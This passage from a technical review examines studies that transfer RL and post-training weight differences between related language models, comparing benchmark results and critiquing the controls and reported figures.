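The order of the steps makes a large difference. SFT after RL appears to have erased the benefit, and grafting before SFT kept less than a third of it. A developer who wanted to add RL skills to a model would therefore do better to graft last.

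The graft also recovered 11.7 of the 13.3 points that 100 steps of direct RL gained. This is the most important comparison for verification because it measures the graft against the training stage it replaces. Direct RL was still improving at 100 steps, so a longer run might have widened the gap. Producing the vector also took considerable compute, since the selected source checkpoints came from steps 120 and 160 of the two rounds. But the RL happened on another model, and the same vector was then used for every target document.

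### Transferring tool use

The third PaST experiment is the most relevant to agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling outside software. It used ToolBench, a collection of more than 16,000 software interfaces (APIs) in 50 categories. The test prompts gave only the names of the available APIs, so the model had to rely on its SFT training for what each one did and what inputs it needed.

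Tang and colleagues ran RL only in the Movies category. GPT-4o-mini simulated the APIs, returning either a plausible result or an error message. The model received a small reward for each valid call and a larger one, assigned by GPT-4.1, for solving the task. It lost reward for failed calls, inventing APIs, and using all five turns without finishing. They then added the weight change from RL to models trained with SFT on the APIs of 20 other categories. The average success rate rose from 21.9% to 32.2%, and every category improved.

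An agent has to choose an action, read the result and change its plan, and SFT on API descriptions gives it little practice at this. In one example, a user asked for an Instagram post from an account that turned out to be private. The SFT model responded to the error by calling APIs that didn't exist, while the grafted model told the user that the account was private. RL on films can't have taught the model anything about Instagram's APIs, so this kind of transfer is closer to a general skill than improvement on similar questions would be. If it holds up, a developer could train an agent's habits into one undeclared model and add them to another trained only on the documentation.

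The evidence is thin in places. The 20 target categories contain 189 test queries, 44 of them in one category. Advertising and SMS, where the SFT model had scored zero, have three queries each, so the reported rise in SMS to 11.1% over three runs is one success in nine attempts. Much of the average gain could also come from finishing on time and avoiding invented names, which are useful habits for an agent but simpler than planning.

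The donor and the recipient were also very closely related. Both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and went through the same kind of SFT, though on different APIs. Grafting into a model with a long and unrelated training history is a harder test.

### How large the changes are and how much they overlap

Tang and colleagues attribute their results to SFT and RL changing the model's weights in nearly orthogonal directions. The cosine between the two changes, averaged over the model's layers, was −0.0018 for LooGLE, −0.0019 for SQuAD and −0.0020 for ToolBench, where the RL algorithm was PPO instead of GRPO. Unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always close to orthogonal, so Tang and colleagues also compared changes of the same type. Two SFT changes learned from different LooGLE documents had a cosine of 0.031, and two RL changes had a cosine of 0.026.

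These comparisons show that the method can detect a shared direction when there is one. But a cosine of 0.031 is still an angle of about 88 degrees, so even two SFT changes have little in common by this measure. The finding extends beyond Qwen2.5. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) examined 12 post-training sequences across eight model families and found that RL changes were nearly orthogonal to the SFT changes they followed, at least in the part of each change that remixes a layer's existing input and output directions. When SFT and RL started separately from the same base model, the two changes were weakly aligned.

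Length differs far more than direction. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple before Integration*, compared two public models that other researchers had trained separately from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one with SFT and one with RL, on the same mathematics dataset. They report three structural differences between the task vectors:

- The SFT vector is about 30 times as long as the RL vector. In most layers, its length is between 15 and 20, while the RL vector's is below 1.
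- The vectors have opposite signs at 44.91% of the weights.
- Their largest changes are in different parts of the network. For example, 19.9% of the weights in the normalisation layers are among the top tenth of SFT changes, compared with 14.6% for RL.

Yuan and colleagues describe the sign disagreement as severe interference. But two unrelated vectors would disagree at about 50% of the weights, so 45% is slightly less disagreement than expected by chance, which fits the weak alignment that Qi and colleagues found. Keeping only the top tenth of each vector reduced the conflict to 7.1% of the remaining RL changes, but chance alone would give about 5%, because most of those weights no longer have an SFT change to conflict with. The details of the third difference are uncertain because, for the model's output layer, RL has the larger share of top changes in the paper's text but SFT does in its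 table.

The gap in length is probably the most important of the three. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reports a wider gap, with average lengths of about 0.03 for RL changes and 7.4 for SFT changes, a ratio of nearly 250.

This affects how to read the results of Zbeeb and colleagues, because their paper doesn't make clear whether the GRPO run started from the base or from the SFT checkpoint. If it started from the base, their "reasoning vector" also contains the reversed SFT change, which could be far larger than the RL change. If the two changes are orthogonal and the SFT change is 30 times as long, it would make up 900/901, or 99.9%, of the vector's squared length. Adding the vector to a model would then mostly subtract GSM8K fine-tuning and add very little RL. That could still raise scores, for instance if SFT had taught the donor to write short answers and the reversal made the recipient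 write longer ones, but the gain would have almost nothing to do with RL. The ratio in their donor pair may have been different, and measuring it would take only the two checkpoints and their common base.

### Adding an RL change to a separately trained SFT model

Yuan and colleagues wanted a single model with the strengths of both SFT and RL. Their method is called DoTS, for Decoupled Test-time Synthesis. It keeps the largest 30% of the changes in each task vector, sets the rest to zero, and stretches what remains back to the original length. It then searches for the best pair of scaling factors:

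θ(new) = θ(base) + λ₁ · τ(SFT) + λ₂ · τ(RL)

The search tries 100 pairs of factors on 64 questions, without needing the correct answers. For each pair, it samples several answers to each question, and it favours the pair whose answers to the same question agree most often. A model that always repeats the same nonsense would be consistent as well, so the method also considers how well the merged model predicts the text of the questions.

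The most useful result on grafting comes from an ablation that set both factors to 1 and kept every change. Since θ(base) + τ(SFT) is the SFT model, this ablation simply adds the RL vector to the SFT model. The base model averaged 19.0% on these six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 22.2 | 22.3 | 52.8 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 43.7 | 44.1 |
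| RL only | 25.1 | 15.3 | 62.0 | 84.4 | 39.3 | 46.8 | 45.5 |
| Plain graft of RL onto SFT | 29.4 | 23.9 | 60.7 | 85.4 | 40.4 | 47.3 | 47.8 |
| Full DoTS method | 32.9 | 23.8 | 63.2 | 86.8 | 42.6 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| SFT followed by an actual RL run | 25.8 | 23.1 | 62.7 | 87.2 | 39.7 | 50.4 | 48.2 |

The plain graft raised the SFT model's score by 3.7 points, compared with 4.1 for the model trained with SFT and then RL. This is strong support for grafting, because the RL run started from the base model and never involved the SFT model. The RL change was only about one thirtieth the length of the SFT change, yet it alone took the base model from 19.0% to 45.5%.

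The same vector added 26.5 points to the base model but only 3.7 to the SFT model, presumably because SFT had already taught it most of what RL would have. So a recipient's gain from adding the vector is a poor measure of how much the donor learned, and a small gain doesn't mean the RL change failed to transfer.

The full RL model scores 45.5% in the paper's main table and 44.6% in a later test of sparse vectors, so differences of about a point mean little here. DoTS's 1.1-point lead over sequential training is close to that variation, while the graft's 3.7-point difference is well outside it. DoTS is claimed to need only 3% of the compute of other methods, but that figure includes only the search for scaling factors, not the two training runs that produced the vectors.

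Other ways of combining the same two models failed. TIES with its original settings averaged 37.8%, and DARE averaged 14.5%, which is below the base model's score. Yuan and colleagues attribute both failures to the size of the SFT vector, which dominates the sign election in TIES and is too large for DARE. The plain graft worked, so an inspector should not conclude from a failed merge that the skill could not have been moved.

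Results on a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, were mixed. The SFT model averaged 7.9%, the RL model 8.6% and the DoTS merge 9.9%. A better SFT model, trained on data that included harder problems, averaged 17.3% alone and 22.6% after merging with the same RL vector. The RL vector from a model that scored 8.6% therefore improved a model that scored twice as high, although the search had tuned both scaling factors.

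### Controls that would identify RL as the source

A graft can raise a score without transferring any skill from RL. It might restore something the recipient lost in SFT, or change the format and length of its answers. One control is to add a random vector of the same norm instead. If the random vector raises the score as much, the gain doesn't depend on the direction of the RL update. None of the three main studies reports this test.

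*Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* isolates the reinforcement-learning (RL) step by subtracting the actual checkpoint from before RL, so the difference contains no supervised fine-tuning. Suxin Ji and colleagues ran RL on text-only mathematics problems and moved the change to models that answer questions about images. Simply adding the whole change to Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a vision-language model from Alibaba, gave small gains on two mathematical tests. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 76.1% on MathVista, which asks mathematical questions about images, and from 37.5% to 39.5% on the harder MathVision. On MMStar, a more general test, it fell by 0.1 points.

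The gains were much larger when the donor kept only the strongest direction of the RL change in each block of weights, rescaled to the length of the full change. Blending this altered donor into the recipient at 5% raised the recipient's score to 81.0% on MathVista and 49.0% on MathVision. Ten random directions of the same length averaged 74.05% on MathVista, slightly below the unmodified recipient, and the weakest directions of the RL change gave 73.1%. The result held across three training runs of the donor with different random seeds, where the strongest-direction blend averaged 4.1 points more than a blend with the full change.

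This is good evidence that something specific in the RL change transferred. It fits *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026), which reports that a single direction of the change preserves most of the performance of the model that was trained. But a gain of 11.5 points on MathVision from a 5% blend is surprisingly large, and the test has only 304 problems. In Idefics2, an older vision-language model, the same procedure added 2.2 points on MathVista and 0.3 on MathVision. An independent replication would be valuable.

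Comparison with a random vector doesn't rule out that SFT on the same problems would have produced an equally useful change. Testing this requires adding an SFT vector, rescaled to the length of the RL vector, to the same recipient. For Zbeeb and colleagues, adding the reversed SFT change by itself would also be useful. For PaST, the natural comparison is further SFT on the questions used for RL, with the resulting change transferred in the same way. If the RL vector still did better, the training examples alone could not explain the gain.

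The choice of SFT answers matters too, because the boundary between SFT and RL is not sharp. Suppose a model samples eight answers to a question and two are correct. REINFORCE, the simplest RL algorithm of this type, gives the correct answers a reward of 1 and the others 0. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that its update then has the same direction as SFT on the two correct answers, but is one quarter the size because one quarter of the answers were correct. GRPO also lowers the probability of the wrong answers. But much of the difference between RL and SFT may come from the model repeatedly generating new answers and learning from the ones that score well.

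*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) tests this idea on entire training runs. It reports that supervised training on the answers a model generated during RL recovers the abilities RL gave it. Answers saved from the RL run of a 1.7-billion-weight model could also teach a 0.6-billion-weight model, without access to the larger model's final checkpoint.

The most demanding control is a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) vector trained on answers saved from the donor's RL run. If this vector transferred the skill as well as the RL vector, the skill would still have come from the RL run, since that run produced and scored the answers. But an inspector could not tell from the transfer's success or the recipient's new ability whether the donor's last training step had been RL or SFT.

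## Moving chat training onto another base model

Companies usually publish a base model and a finished chat model but none of the checkpoints in between. Most grafts between released models therefore transfer the combined effect of all the training after pre-training. That training is longer and more varied than in the controlled experiments, but these grafts rarely isolate the effect of RL.

### Llama 2's chat training in Chinese

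Huang and colleagues wanted a Traditional Chinese chat model without repeating RLHF, which would have required human feedback in Chinese. They trained the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 on a further 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese and added the chat vector at full strength. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same Chinese model on about 80,000 examples generated by GPT-4. They also tried starting from Llama-2-chat and then training it on Chinese.

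GPT-4 graded the answers to 80 translated questions on a scale where its own answers counted as 10. In a separate safety test, GPT-3.5 judged the answers to 200 Chinese prompts in each of seven categories.

| Model | Answer quality | Unsafe answers (insults) | Unsafe answers (crime) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Llama 2 + chat vector | 7.03 | 13.5% | 8.0% |
| Chinese Llama 2, fine-tuned | 6.13 | 66.0% | 37.5% |
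| Chinese Llama 2, fine-tuned, + chat vector | 7.37 | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-2-chat, then Chinese training and fine-tuning | 6.46 | 13.0% | 14.5% |

The graft scored higher than fine-tuning on GPT-4's examples, and combining them scored highest. The graft's effect on safety was larger, except in categories where the fine-tuned model was already safe. On physical harm, for example, the unsafe rate was 1.5% before the graft and 2.0% after. The last row suggests that Chinese training undid part of Llama-2-chat's earlier training. SFT after RL had a similar effect in the PaST experiments, so grafting last seems better for chat training too.

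Huang and colleagues report no score for multi-turn chat, only a single printed conversation. The Chinese fine-tuning examples each contained one question and one answer, so they gave the model no practice at longer exchanges. In the printed conversation, the user asks the model to remember the phrase "lightning bolt". The grafted model recalls it later, while the version of Llama-2-chat with Chinese training does not.

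The chat vector also brought a tendency to answer in English, which was worst in Chinese-LLaMA, a model that other researchers had adapted to Chinese. With the full vector, only 65.0% of its answers to the 80 questions and 20.9% of its answers to the safety prompts were in Chinese. Halving the vector fixed the language almost completely, but answer quality fell from 7.07 to 4.61 and unsafe answers about insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. Scaling the vector down weakens the wanted behaviour as well as the unwanted. Fine-tuning on Chinese examples before adding the vector avoided this trade-off. With half the vector, the fine-tuned model answered entirely in Chinese, scored 7.89, and gave unsafe answers about insults only 1.5% of the time.

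The method also worked in Korean, where a grafted Llama 2 scored 6.08, compared with 4.15 for a fine-tuned one. Breeze, a Chinese adaptation of Mistral's 7-billion-weight model, had a different vocabulary from its donor. Huang and colleagues left out the layers with one row per token and added half of the remaining difference. The result scored 7.77, compared with 7.34 for Breeze's own chat version, so a graft can work between models with different vocabularies if the rest of the network still corresponds.

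### From one version of a model to the next

A new base model makes the old version's post-training outdated unless developers can reuse the weight difference. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Pin-Jie Lin and colleagues moved differences in both directions between the 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1. Their tests included MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (general knowledge) and IFEval (obeying explicit instructions). The figures are percentages.

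| Model | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.0 base | 55.6 | 17.3 | 22.3 | 66.7 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.0 base + difference from 3.1 | 82.8 | 44.7 | 25.9 | 70.0 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1 | 28.8 | 31.5 | 64.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6 | 19.3 | 21.9 | 66.8 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base + difference from 3.0 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 32.6 | 65.1 | 83.3 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5 | 50.3 | 31.3 | 72.9 | 80.5 |

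The MATH column is the most informative because the two base models score within two points of each other, yet Meta's post-training added 31.0 points to 3.1 and only 11.5 to 3.0. The grafts kept most of this difference. The 3.1 post-training added 27.4 points to the 3.0 base, and the 3.0 post-training added 10.6 to the 3.1 base. The gain therefore depended much more on the post-training than on the base that received it. GPQA is an exception, since the backward graft gained only 3.6 points, compared with the donor's 9.4.

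Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, ran the forward graft at Meta on models with 8 and 70 billion weights. They report that the larger grafted model reached about 95% of the performance of Llama 3.1 Instruct. Comparing the graft with its donor, Llama 3.0 Instruct, better shows how much survived the move. Averaged over their twelve benchmarks, the 70-billion-weight graft scored 75.9 and its donor 76.2, so almost nothing was lost. At 8 billion weights, the graft averaged 59.9 and the donor 58.9.

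Tool use also transferred. On API-Bank, which tests how well models call software interfaces, the small Llama 3.1 base model scored 24.8%, the graft 51.9%, the donor 48.9% and Llama 3.1 Instruct 82.1%. At the large size, the base model scored 13.3%, the graft 82.9% and the donor 85.2%.

However, gains over a base model can exaggerate how much ability moved. The 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 base scored 1.3% on GSM8K, while the 8-billion-weight base scored 50.0%. The larger model is very unlikely to be worse at school arithmetic, so its low score probably reflects a failure to answer in the required format. If so, part of the 91-point gain from the graft comes from a change of format.

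Neither paper establishes how Meta produced Llama 3.1's base weights. Plain grafts between separately pre-trained models usually fail, so the success of these grafts suggests that Meta trained Llama 3.1 starting from Llama 3.0 or from a checkpoint that both versions share.

Specialised training can also be transferred this way. Cao and colleagues took the weight difference between a community-made medical model and the Llama 3.0 base and added it to the Llama 3.1 base. The resulting model averages 89.8% across six medical tests, compared with 93.0% for the original medical model and 77.5% for Llama 3.0 Instruct. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on each of three languages and added each weight change to Llama 3.1 Instruct, which already had its own post-training. Accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test rose from 27.7% to 43.2% in Turkish and from 27.6% to 32.3% in Malagasy.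 It fell from 33.0% to 32.3% in Sinhala, but Llama 3.1 Instruct was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0 model.

A small test by Cao and colleagues is less encouraging. They trained the Llama 3.1 base on a single invented biography (for 125 steps with the 8-billion-weight model), then added the difference in weights between Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct and the original base. The resulting model answered 76.7% of questions about the biography correctly. But on BFCL, another test of tool use, it scored 56.5%, compared with 67.9% for Llama 3.1 Instruct. Without the biography training, adding the difference would have produced exactly Llama 3.1 Instruct, so any real loss must come from that training. Cao and colleagues suggest that variation in the test set-up and the lack of a final cool-down phase in their training may have contributed to the lower score.

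### How close two versions must be

Too little of Llama's training history is public for a controlled test of distance, so Lin and colleagues used OLMo 2, a 7-billion-weight model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout pre-training. Checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 come from the main stage, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps. Checkpoints 4 and 5 come from a short later stage on higher-quality data, after 6,000 and 12,000 steps. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, using only SFT, and added each resulting weight difference to the other four checkpoints. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, with recipients across the top.

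| Difference added | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| From checkpoint 1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| From checkpoint 2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| From checkpoint 3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| From checkpoint 4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| From checkpoint 5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
| Recipient's own fine-tuning | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

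Between the last two checkpoints, a graft did about as well as fine-tuning the recipient directly, and in one direction slightly better. But a difference from too early a checkpoint did severe damage, and checkpoint 5 fell from 65.5% to 17.3% when given the one from checkpoint 2. Sharing an ancestor is therefore not enough for a graft to work, which fits the first-order argument.

Lin and colleagues conclude that grafts work best within a linearly connected region. They infer this from the pattern of scores and did not measure the error along the lines between checkpoints. The number of training steps between two checkpoints is a poor guide to whether a graft will work. Checkpoints 1 and 2 are 300,000 steps apart, and each gained from the other. Checkpoints 3 and 4 are only about 6,000 steps apart, but checkpoint 3 lost 1.8 points with the difference from checkpoint 4, while the reverse graft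 gained 4.1.

A possible reason is that the later stage of pre-training had already taught the model much of the mathematics. Fine-tuning added 36.0 points to checkpoint 3 but only 11.2 to checkpoint 4. The weight change from fine-tuning checkpoint 4 may mostly draw on abilities that checkpoint 3 lacked. If so, a weight difference from RL, which is often thought to make better use of existing skills, would need a recipient that already has those skills.

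A graft can also be a starting point for more training. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the grafted models on the same mathematics data, even the badly damaged ones recovered. Checkpoint 5 with the difference from checkpoint 1 added rose from 19.6% to 78.6%, 3.1 points higher than checkpoint 5 fine-tuned without the graft. The grafted models also learned faster. But they had in effect been trained on the mathematics data twice, once in the donor and once in the recipient, so part of their advantage may come from the extra training. A fairer baseline would have fine-tuned the plain checkpoint for twice as long.

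Repeating the process across versions helped in some cases. At each checkpoint, the researchers grafted on the weight difference from the previous one, fine-tuned, and carried the new difference to the next. At checkpoint 3 this reached 67.0%, compared with 62.7% for a single graft followed by fine-tuning and 60.4% for fine-tuning alone. At checkpoint 5, repeating was only 0.3 points ahead of the single graft.

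### CantoneseLLM v2

Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, applied the chat-vector method to two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which write out their reasoning before answering. They trained each base model on 784 million tokens of text, mostly in Chinese and related to Hong Kong, then added the chat vector from an official Qwen3 model. One base model was an ordinary network with 8 billion weights. The other was a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, only about 3 billion of which are active at a time, because a router sends each token through a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts.

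| Model | English MMLU | Cantonese MMLU | Hong Kong culture | Linguistics | Academic and professional | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B donor | 81.08 | 76.68 | 57.94 | 39.50 | 81.61 | 67.36 |
| 8B graft | 80.04 | 76.96 | 66.67 | 41.50 | 82.36 | 69.51 |
| 30B donor | 86.65 | 82.52 | 68.65 | 57.00 | 86.70 | 76.30 |
| 30B graft | 80.71 | 80.26 | 70.24 | 55.00 | 85.59 | 74.36 |

The reported gain of 3.18% and loss of 2.55% are relative changes, equal to 2.15 and 1.94 points. The 8-billion-weight graft improved mainly on Hong Kong culture, as expected from a recipient trained on local text. The larger graft lost the most on the English test, where Cheng and colleagues found that it had trouble ending around 4% of its answers. Even if all of those answers would otherwise have been correct, they would explain only about 4 of the 5.9 points lost.

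Cheng and colleagues suggest that the router may have sent English tokens to experts that the extra training had adapted to Chinese. They have not tested this, but propose recording which experts handle English and Cantonese text before and after each step. The comparison can't show that mixture-of-experts models are harder to graft, because the donors' post-training also differed. The larger donor was a dedicated reasoning model, while the smaller one could answer with or without reasoning. The distance the weights moved during the extra training is an unlikely explanation, since their overall length changed by only 0.044% in the larger recipient and 0.085% in the smaller.

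Multiple-choice scores also did not reveal a language problem. When asked in Cantonese, the smaller graft still reasoned in Simplified Chinese, as its donor did. In one printed example, the larger graft began in Cantonese and drifted towards formal written Chinese. The smaller graft reasoned about as much as its donor, averaging 468 tokens compared with 491, while the larger graft reasoned more than its donor, averaging 1,442 compared with 1,042. Translation between Cantonese and written Chinese did not improve, because the donors lacked that skill.

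To fix these problems, Cheng and colleagues trained the grafted models further. They began with SFT, which cut the average scores to 48.99 and 61.90. Many of the Cantonese training examples had short reasoning, and a quarter of those for the smaller model had none. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers and, in its standard form, samples no new answers during training. RL came last and brought the averages to 62.80 and 73.16. Both finished models could reason in Cantonese, but they scored lower than the grafts they started from. Further training can therefore lower a grafted model's scores, depending partly on the training data.

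### How much of the transferred training was RL

The donors in these studies had very different amounts of RL.

| Donor | Training included in the difference |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | SFT and RLHF, not separated |
| Tülu 2 DPO | SFT and DPO, no RL |
| Llama 3.0 and 3.1 Instruct | SFT, DPO and possibly RL, not separated |
| Tülu 3, Tülu 3.1 and OLMo 2 Instruct | SFT, then DPO, then RL |
| Lin and colleagues' language and mathematics models | SFT only |
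| Medical Llama | Instruction fine-tuning, with no RL reported |
| Qwen3 chat models | Alibaba's whole post-training, not separated |

The Llama 3 entry depends on what counts as RL. Cao and colleagues describe the post-training they moved as several rounds of SFT, DPO and RL. But they classify DPO as a form of RL, and it's the only RL method for which they cite Meta's Llama 3 report. So those grafts may contain little or no training on freshly sampled and scored answers.

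A donor trained without RL can produce nearly the same chat behaviour. Huang and colleagues also added the difference from Tülu 2 DPO to their Chinese Llama 2, which then scored 6.85, compared with 7.03 using the difference from Llama-2-chat. They could not compare either graft with an RLHF run because they did not have Meta's RLHF data. The safety results also don't establish RLHF as the source, since example refusals in SFT can teach a model to decline harmful requests too.

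The best evidence on the RL part is in an appendix by Lin and colleagues. Tülu 3, built on Llama 3.1, and OLMo 2 both have a public checkpoint after each stage of post-training. Lin and colleagues subtracted the base model from each checkpoint, then added the Tülu 3 differences to Llama 3.0 and the OLMo 2 differences to three earlier OLMo 2 checkpoints. One of those three was from the later stage of pre-training, close to the donor's base, and another was checkpoint 3. The remaining one scored only 2.5% on GSM8K, and none of the differences improved that score. The table gives GSM8K accuracy for the other three models after the differences were added.

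| Stages included | Tülu 3 donor | Graft on Llama 3.0 | OLMo 2 donor | Graft on close checkpoint | Graft on checkpoint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 55.6 | 67.2 | 63.7 | 24.4 |
| SFT | 76.2 | 71.8 | 71.7 | 71.1 | 31.7 |
| SFT and DPO | 84.1 | 81.1 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 40.4 |
| SFT, DPO and RL | 87.9 | 85.1 | 85.3 | 82.8 | 40.2 |

Within each column, the last two models differ only by the RL step, so the difference between their scores measures the effect of grafting that step onto a recipient that already has the SFT and DPO changes. The RL step added 3.8 points to Tülu 3 and 4.0 to the graft on Llama 3.0. It added 2.8 points to OLMo 2 and 2.9 to the graft on the close checkpoint. This is direct evidence that an RL change can still work after being moved to another base model.

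The evidence is narrow. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the two gains amount to about 53 and 38 questions. On MATH, the RL step raised Tülu 3's score by 1.0 point but lowered the graft's by 0.5, and on IFEval it slightly lowered both. These recipients also received the donor's own SFT and DPO changes, which makes this an easier case than adding RL to a sibling with separate fine-tuning. The gains are too small to show whether long RL training for reasoning would transfer equally well.

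A successful chat graft is weak evidence that RL-trained skill has transferred, because most or all of the gain can come from SFT and DPO. In the graft of Tülu 3 onto Llama 3.0, SFT and DPO account for 25.5 of the 29.5 points gained on GSM8K and for the whole gain on IFEval. At checkpoint 3 of OLMo 2, adding the full weight difference, including the RL step, raised GSM8K from 24.4% to 40.2%, while the graft without the RL step scored 40.4%.

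## Moving reasoning training between sibling models

When Lin and colleagues grafted post-training onto Llama 3.0, the RL step added about four points on school mathematics. Reasoning models beat their non-reasoning siblings by much more, often by 50 points on competition problems, so a graft between them is a harder test of whether a skill transfers.

### From Nemotron to Tülu 3

The clearest example comes from Horoi, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs*. They used models with 8 billion weights that all descend from the Llama 3.1 base. Meta trained Llama 3.1 Instruct from that base, and NVIDIA trained Instruct further to make Nemotron-Nano, which writes out long chains of reasoning. Separately, the research institute AI2 trained Tülu 3 from the same base. Tülu 3 is therefore a sibling of Instruct and had none of Nemotron's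 reasoning training. The graft was:

θ(new) = θ(Tülu 3) + [θ(Nemotron) − θ(Llama 3.1 Instruct)]

Horoi and colleagues also tried an aligned version, in which they first used the network's symmetries to bring Tülu 3's weights closer to Instruct's. They ran each test with eight random seeds. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | MATH-500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | Reported average |
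|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 45.9 | 21.9 | 14.1 | 28.8 | 3.3 | 23.9 | 30.8 |
| Tülu 3 | 39.6 | 15.4 | 16.1 | 24.7 | 4.6 | 23.6 | 29.3 |
| Plain graft | 83.4 | 42.3 | 58.8 | 87.2 | 55.9 | 49.0 | 63.3 |
| Aligned graft | 83.8 | 42.5 | 57.5 | 90.0 | 61.2 | 49.2 | 64.4 |
| Nemotron-Nano | 91.4 | 53.7 | 60.7 | 92.5 | 58.4 | 54.2 | 69.7 |

Tülu 3's reported average was 40.4 points below Nemotron's. The plain graft closed about 84% of that gap (34.0 points), and the aligned graft closed about 87%. However, the reported averages don't match the six scores in each row. Tülu 3's scores average 20.7, not 29.3, and the plain graft's average 62.8. Recalculated from those scores, the shares are 88% and 91%.

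The mismatch would disappear in every row if the averages included a seventh test on which Tülu 3 scored about 81% and the plain graft about 67%. This explanation is a guess, but if it's right, the graft made Tülu 3 worse at whatever that test measured. Either way, most of the reasoning ability transferred.

On AIME 2024, Tülu 3 scored 4.6% (standard error ± 0.9 points), the plain graft 55.9% (± 0.6), the aligned graft 61.2% (± 1.4) and Nemotron 58.4% (± 2.0). Horoi and colleagues call it surprising that the aligned graft beat its donor, Nemotron, but the 2.8-point difference is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 2.4. The 5.3-point gain from alignment is much larger than the variation between seeds, but it amounts to fewer than two of the competition's 30 problems.

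Alignment helped only a little overall, and most of that benefit came from rotations inside the attention layers. When Horoi and colleagues compared the weights of Tülu 3 and Instruct, they found that the existing order of the neurons was always the best match. This supports the expectation that siblings keep the neuron order of their common ancestor, even after two organisations have trained them separately.

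The graft did damage other abilities. These results come from single runs.

| Model | IFEval | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MuSR | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 83.5 | 28.3 | 29.5 | 43.0 | 48.0 |
| Plain graft | 59.7 | 29.2 | 27.4 | 37.3 | 41.3 |
| Graft aligned by weights | 60.1 | 29.2 | 27.9 | 37.3 | 41.3 |
| Graft aligned by activations | 80.1 | 12.5 | 28.3 | 40.7 | 35.0 |
| Nemotron-Nano | 79.0 | 31.9 | 31.1 | 33.9 | 46.0 |

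Instruction following, measured by IFEval, fell by 23.8 points. Nemotron itself scored 79.0%, so the drop did not simply come from a weakness in the donor. Aligning the models by their internal activations on sample prompts, instead of by their weights, preserved most of the instruction following but lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, to little better than guessing. Horoi and colleagues report no safety test.

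### How much of Nemotron's reasoning came from RL

Nemotron-Nano is the smallest of the three models in NVIDIA's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025). NVIDIA used RL for reasoning only on the largest, Ultra (253 billion weights), and trained Nano to reason through SFT.

NVIDIA ran that SFT in three stages. In the first, it made four passes through problems in mathematics, code and science, using worked solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. For mathematics, it sampled 16 solutions to each problem and discarded any with the wrong final answer. In the second stage, it mixed in ordinary answers so that users could switch reasoning on or off. The third used a smaller set for chat, instruction following and tool use. After SFT, NVIDIA ran two rounds of preference optimisation, using a relative of DPO, on answers that Nano had generated. One round trained control of the reasoning mode and the other trained instruction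 following.

NVIDIA tested the model before and after the preference rounds. The Nano scores are with reasoning switched on.

| Test | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Nano after SFT | Finished Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 62.5 | 61.3 |
| AIME 2025, first paper | 10.0 | 51.6 | 47.1 |
| MATH-500 | 50.4 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 25.3 | 53.5 | 54.1 |
| BFCL (tool use) | 44.3 | 62.9 | 63.9 |
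| IFEval | 81.8 | 69.9 | 79.3 |

SFT produced all of the gain on both AIME exams and 44.0 of the 45.0 points gained on MATH-500. The preference rounds mostly restored the instruction-following ability that SFT had reduced.

The transplant into Tülu 3 therefore moved the result of distillation, so it isn't evidence that an RL weight change for reasoning can be moved. Nano learned the skill from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, which had learned it by RL, but NVIDIA ran no RL for mathematics on the donor. The experiment does show that a large SFT change can still work after being moved between siblings with separate post-training. SFT changes are usually far larger than RL changes, so the cross terms could have been worse here than in an RL graft, but that doesn't guarantee that a small RL change would work as well.

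Nano's training may also explain why the graft lost points on IFEval. If the SFT change transferred well and the preference change did not, the grafted model would reason at length but follow instructions badly. Grafting the SFT-only version of Nano would test this. If that graft scored about the same on IFEval, the preference training probably contributed little after the transfer.

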